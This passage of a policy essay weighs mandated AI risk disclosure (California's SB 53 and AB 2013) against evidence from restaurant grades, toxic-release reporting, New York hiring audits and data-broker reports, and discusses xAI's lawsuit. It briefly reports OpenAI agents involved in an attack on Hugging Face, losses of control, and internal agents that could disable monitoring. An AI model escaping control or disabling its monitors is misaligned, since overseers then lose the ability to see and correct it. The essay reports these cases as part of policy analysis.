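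The clearest recent changes in practice followed an incident, the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said afterwards that it was putting stronger controls on its agents, testing them in more isolated environments and spending more on the ability to intervene quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. Publicity may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI would have had good reason to repair a broken test environment without it.

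### Evidence from older disclosure rules

Researchers have studied disclosure in other industries long enough to look for its effects on practice and harm. Four disclosure rules are especially useful because they differ in who produces the information and who checks it.

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades have long been the best-known success of disclosure. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared Los Angeles with the rest of California before and after the county introduced grade cards in 1998. They estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. That result became important support for disclosure in general and for the high rating that Fung and colleagues gave the policy.

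*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the 20% estimate does not hold up with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high and would have fallen with or without the cards. The same apparent effect showed up in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but the evidence that the grades reduced illness is now weak. AI incident counts may be just as misleading. If a government introduced a reporting rule after an unusually bad year, the next year would probably look better even if the rule did nothing.

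The US Toxics Release Inventory is closer to AI reporting because factories supply their own figures. Created by Congress in 1986, it requires factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, and some evidence suggests that publication contributed. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the first set of data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the data came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

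Some of the reported reduction did not reflect a real fall in pollution. A factory has to report certain chemicals only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose it uses 10,200 pounds and releases 2,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, its reported releases drop to zero, although its pollution has barely changed. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) uses data from Massachusetts to estimate that this effect could account for up to 40% of the state's reported decline. SB 53 has similar cut-offs. A developer that trains a model with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations does not have to publish a transparency report on it, however dangerous the model is.

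New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest of the four in subject. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to choose between job applicants have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software.

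For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. These counts do not give a compliance rate, because the law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. They have a reason to conclude that it does not if they fear that a low ratio would help rejected applicants to sue. Enforcement has also been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

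California's rules for data brokers resemble SB 53 more closely in how companies report. Brokers buy and sell personal data about people they have no direct relationship with. They must register with the state and publish how many requests they received, such as requests to delete data or stop selling it. For *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), Gueorguieva, King and colleagues visited the websites of all 522 registered brokers before the 1 July 2025 deadline and again 45 days after it.

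Only 9% of the brokers fully met the reporting requirements, a slight improvement on earlier results. About half published the number of deletion requests, and 36% published the number of requests to limit the use of sensitive data. In a random sample of 250 brokers, 43% made it impossible for people to exercise all their rights, and 64% made the process harder than necessary, for instance by requiring the same personal details on several forms. Ideally, practice would have been better after three years of a law that combined disclosure with enforceable rights, but the study cannot show how brokers would have behaved without the law.

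When a broker left a field blank in the state's registry, the registry recorded a zero, so nobody could tell a broker that had received no requests from one that had not counted them. An AI risk report would have the same flaw if its template showed a blank incident field as "0 incidents".

| Rule | Who produces the information | Closest counterpart in AI | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
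| Restaurant grades | Public inspectors | Government testers who grade every product | Inspectors can see most hygiene faults in one visit |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Factories | Energy use and incident counts in a public database | Pounds of a chemical are easier to count than most AI risks |
| New York hiring audits | Auditors whom companies hire | Bias results in a risk report | Thousands of employers, many of them unknown to the city |
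| Data broker reports | Brokers, on their own websites | Transparency reports under SB 53 | Hundreds of companies that few people have heard of |

Large AI developers are probably more likely to publish something than data brokers and New York employers, whose compliance was low. There are only a few such developers, and journalists and campaigners read what they release, so they are more likely to publish something vague than nothing at all. Smaller companies that build AI into their products may behave more like the data brokers.

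### The case against mandated disclosure

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2014) makes the best-known general argument against disclosure laws. Lawmakers have to identify the right information, companies have to supply it clearly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well. If there are four stages and each independently succeeds 70% of the time, the whole process succeeds only 24% of the time. Each new notice also competes with the others for people's attention. Lawmakers still like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, so it can take the place of rules that would work better.

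Much of their evidence concerns documents for ordinary consumers, such as loan terms and privacy notices. A risk report can succeed even if only a few experts read it, as the mortgage lending data did. California's officials said that publishing the state's privacy figures would help academics and consumer advocates analyse companies' behaviour. Because the law required the figures to be public, Gueorguieva and colleagues were able to analyse them and identify the brokers that had not complied. But expert readers cannot correct the problems they find, and the brokers will improve only if the state acts on such findings.

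Shen and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI training data disclosure and identify three gaps. The specification gap is between a law's aim and the facts it requires developers to disclose. The enforcement gap is between the duty to disclose and any check that the disclosure is accurate. The impact gap is between disclosure and a change in what developers do or the public understands. Daniel Ho co-wrote this paper as well as the new study of restaurant grades and the study of data brokers, so the three criticisms are not entirely independent.

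The specification gap is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a writer wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her blog. AB 2013 requires the developer to disclose whether its datasets include personal information or copyrighted material, but she could not learn from a "yes" whether her blog was included. She would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a service that reports whether a particular document is in the training data. To find out how much of the dataset came from blogs like hers, she might need access to a sample or all of it. She could not settle the matter by questioning the finished model, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it.

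Shen and colleagues still see a use for disclosure, but they want lawmakers to start from a specific aim, work out the minimum information that would serve it, and decide in advance how someone will check that information. The same method would work for risk reports. If the aim is to stop developers from releasing models with untested safeguards, developers should have to report the test and its result rather than describe their commitment to safety in general terms.

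Some critics argue that disclosure can make matters worse. Shen and colleagues cite Zalnieriute's warning about "transparency-washing", in which technology companies use openness to create an illusion of substantive change. A 200-page report might persuade lawmakers that they do not need to set safety requirements. A report with obvious gaps can instead give campaigners evidence that requirements are needed. Singer and colleagues expect SB 53's disclosures to inform later rules, but that depends on governments reading the evidence and acting on it.

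A more practical objection is that disclosures can expose a company to liability. The complaint against OpenAI repeatedly uses the company's own disclosures. It counts the losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state. The Associated Press notes that Bonta also cites an OpenAI report that internal agents could disable monitoring, and OpenAI research that found more capable models harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company might reasonably advise it to publish less. However, the complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading reassurances and a lack of transparency, so publishing less carries legal risk too.

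An example with invented numbers shows when publishing a flaw costs a developer less than hiding it. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw that nobody outside the company knows about. If it publishes the flaw, it has a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit that costs $50 million, an expected cost of $5 million. If it keeps quiet and somebody else exposes the flaw, the concealment raises the cost to $300 million. Publishing therefore has the lower expected cost if the chance of exposure is above about 1.7%.

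| Chance that somebody else exposes the flaw | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of publishing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3 million | $5 million | Silence |
| 5% | $15 million | $5 million | Publishing |

A developer does equally well by reporting a problem honestly or hiding it when the chance of exposure is about 1.7%. Independent evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and investigations after incidents all raise that chance, which makes honest reporting more attractive. Governments can also reduce the penalties for admitting a mistake. American pilots who unintentionally break aviation rules can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report it to a confidential scheme run by NASA. A similar scheme for AI would have to exclude reckless companies, and would probably give the public less detail than it gave the regulator.

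A vague report is often the safest choice for a developer's lawyers, because it is neither false nor revealing. A claim such as "We apply appropriate monitoring" would be hard to disprove in court. A form with compulsory fields for coverage, dates and known failures removes this option, but companies are more likely to resist it.

xAI's lawsuit shows how far that resistance can go. The company argues that AB 2013 forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. xAI has appealed. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, respond that food, drug and car companies once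 fought disclosure laws that went on to make their products safer. Rashkovich works for a legal group that has filed a brief against xAI. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the drug law they mention made companies prove that their products were safe and effective before selling them, and that requirement may have done most of the work.

Evidence on whether anyone uses disclosures may matter in xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013. California defends the law as a way to give consumers accurate information for their purchases, while xAI told the lower court that consumers do not care about training data. That court required the state to show a valid interest in the disclosure. xAI wants the appeal judges to apply a much stricter test. If they do, SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois could also be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill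 all AI transparency laws*.
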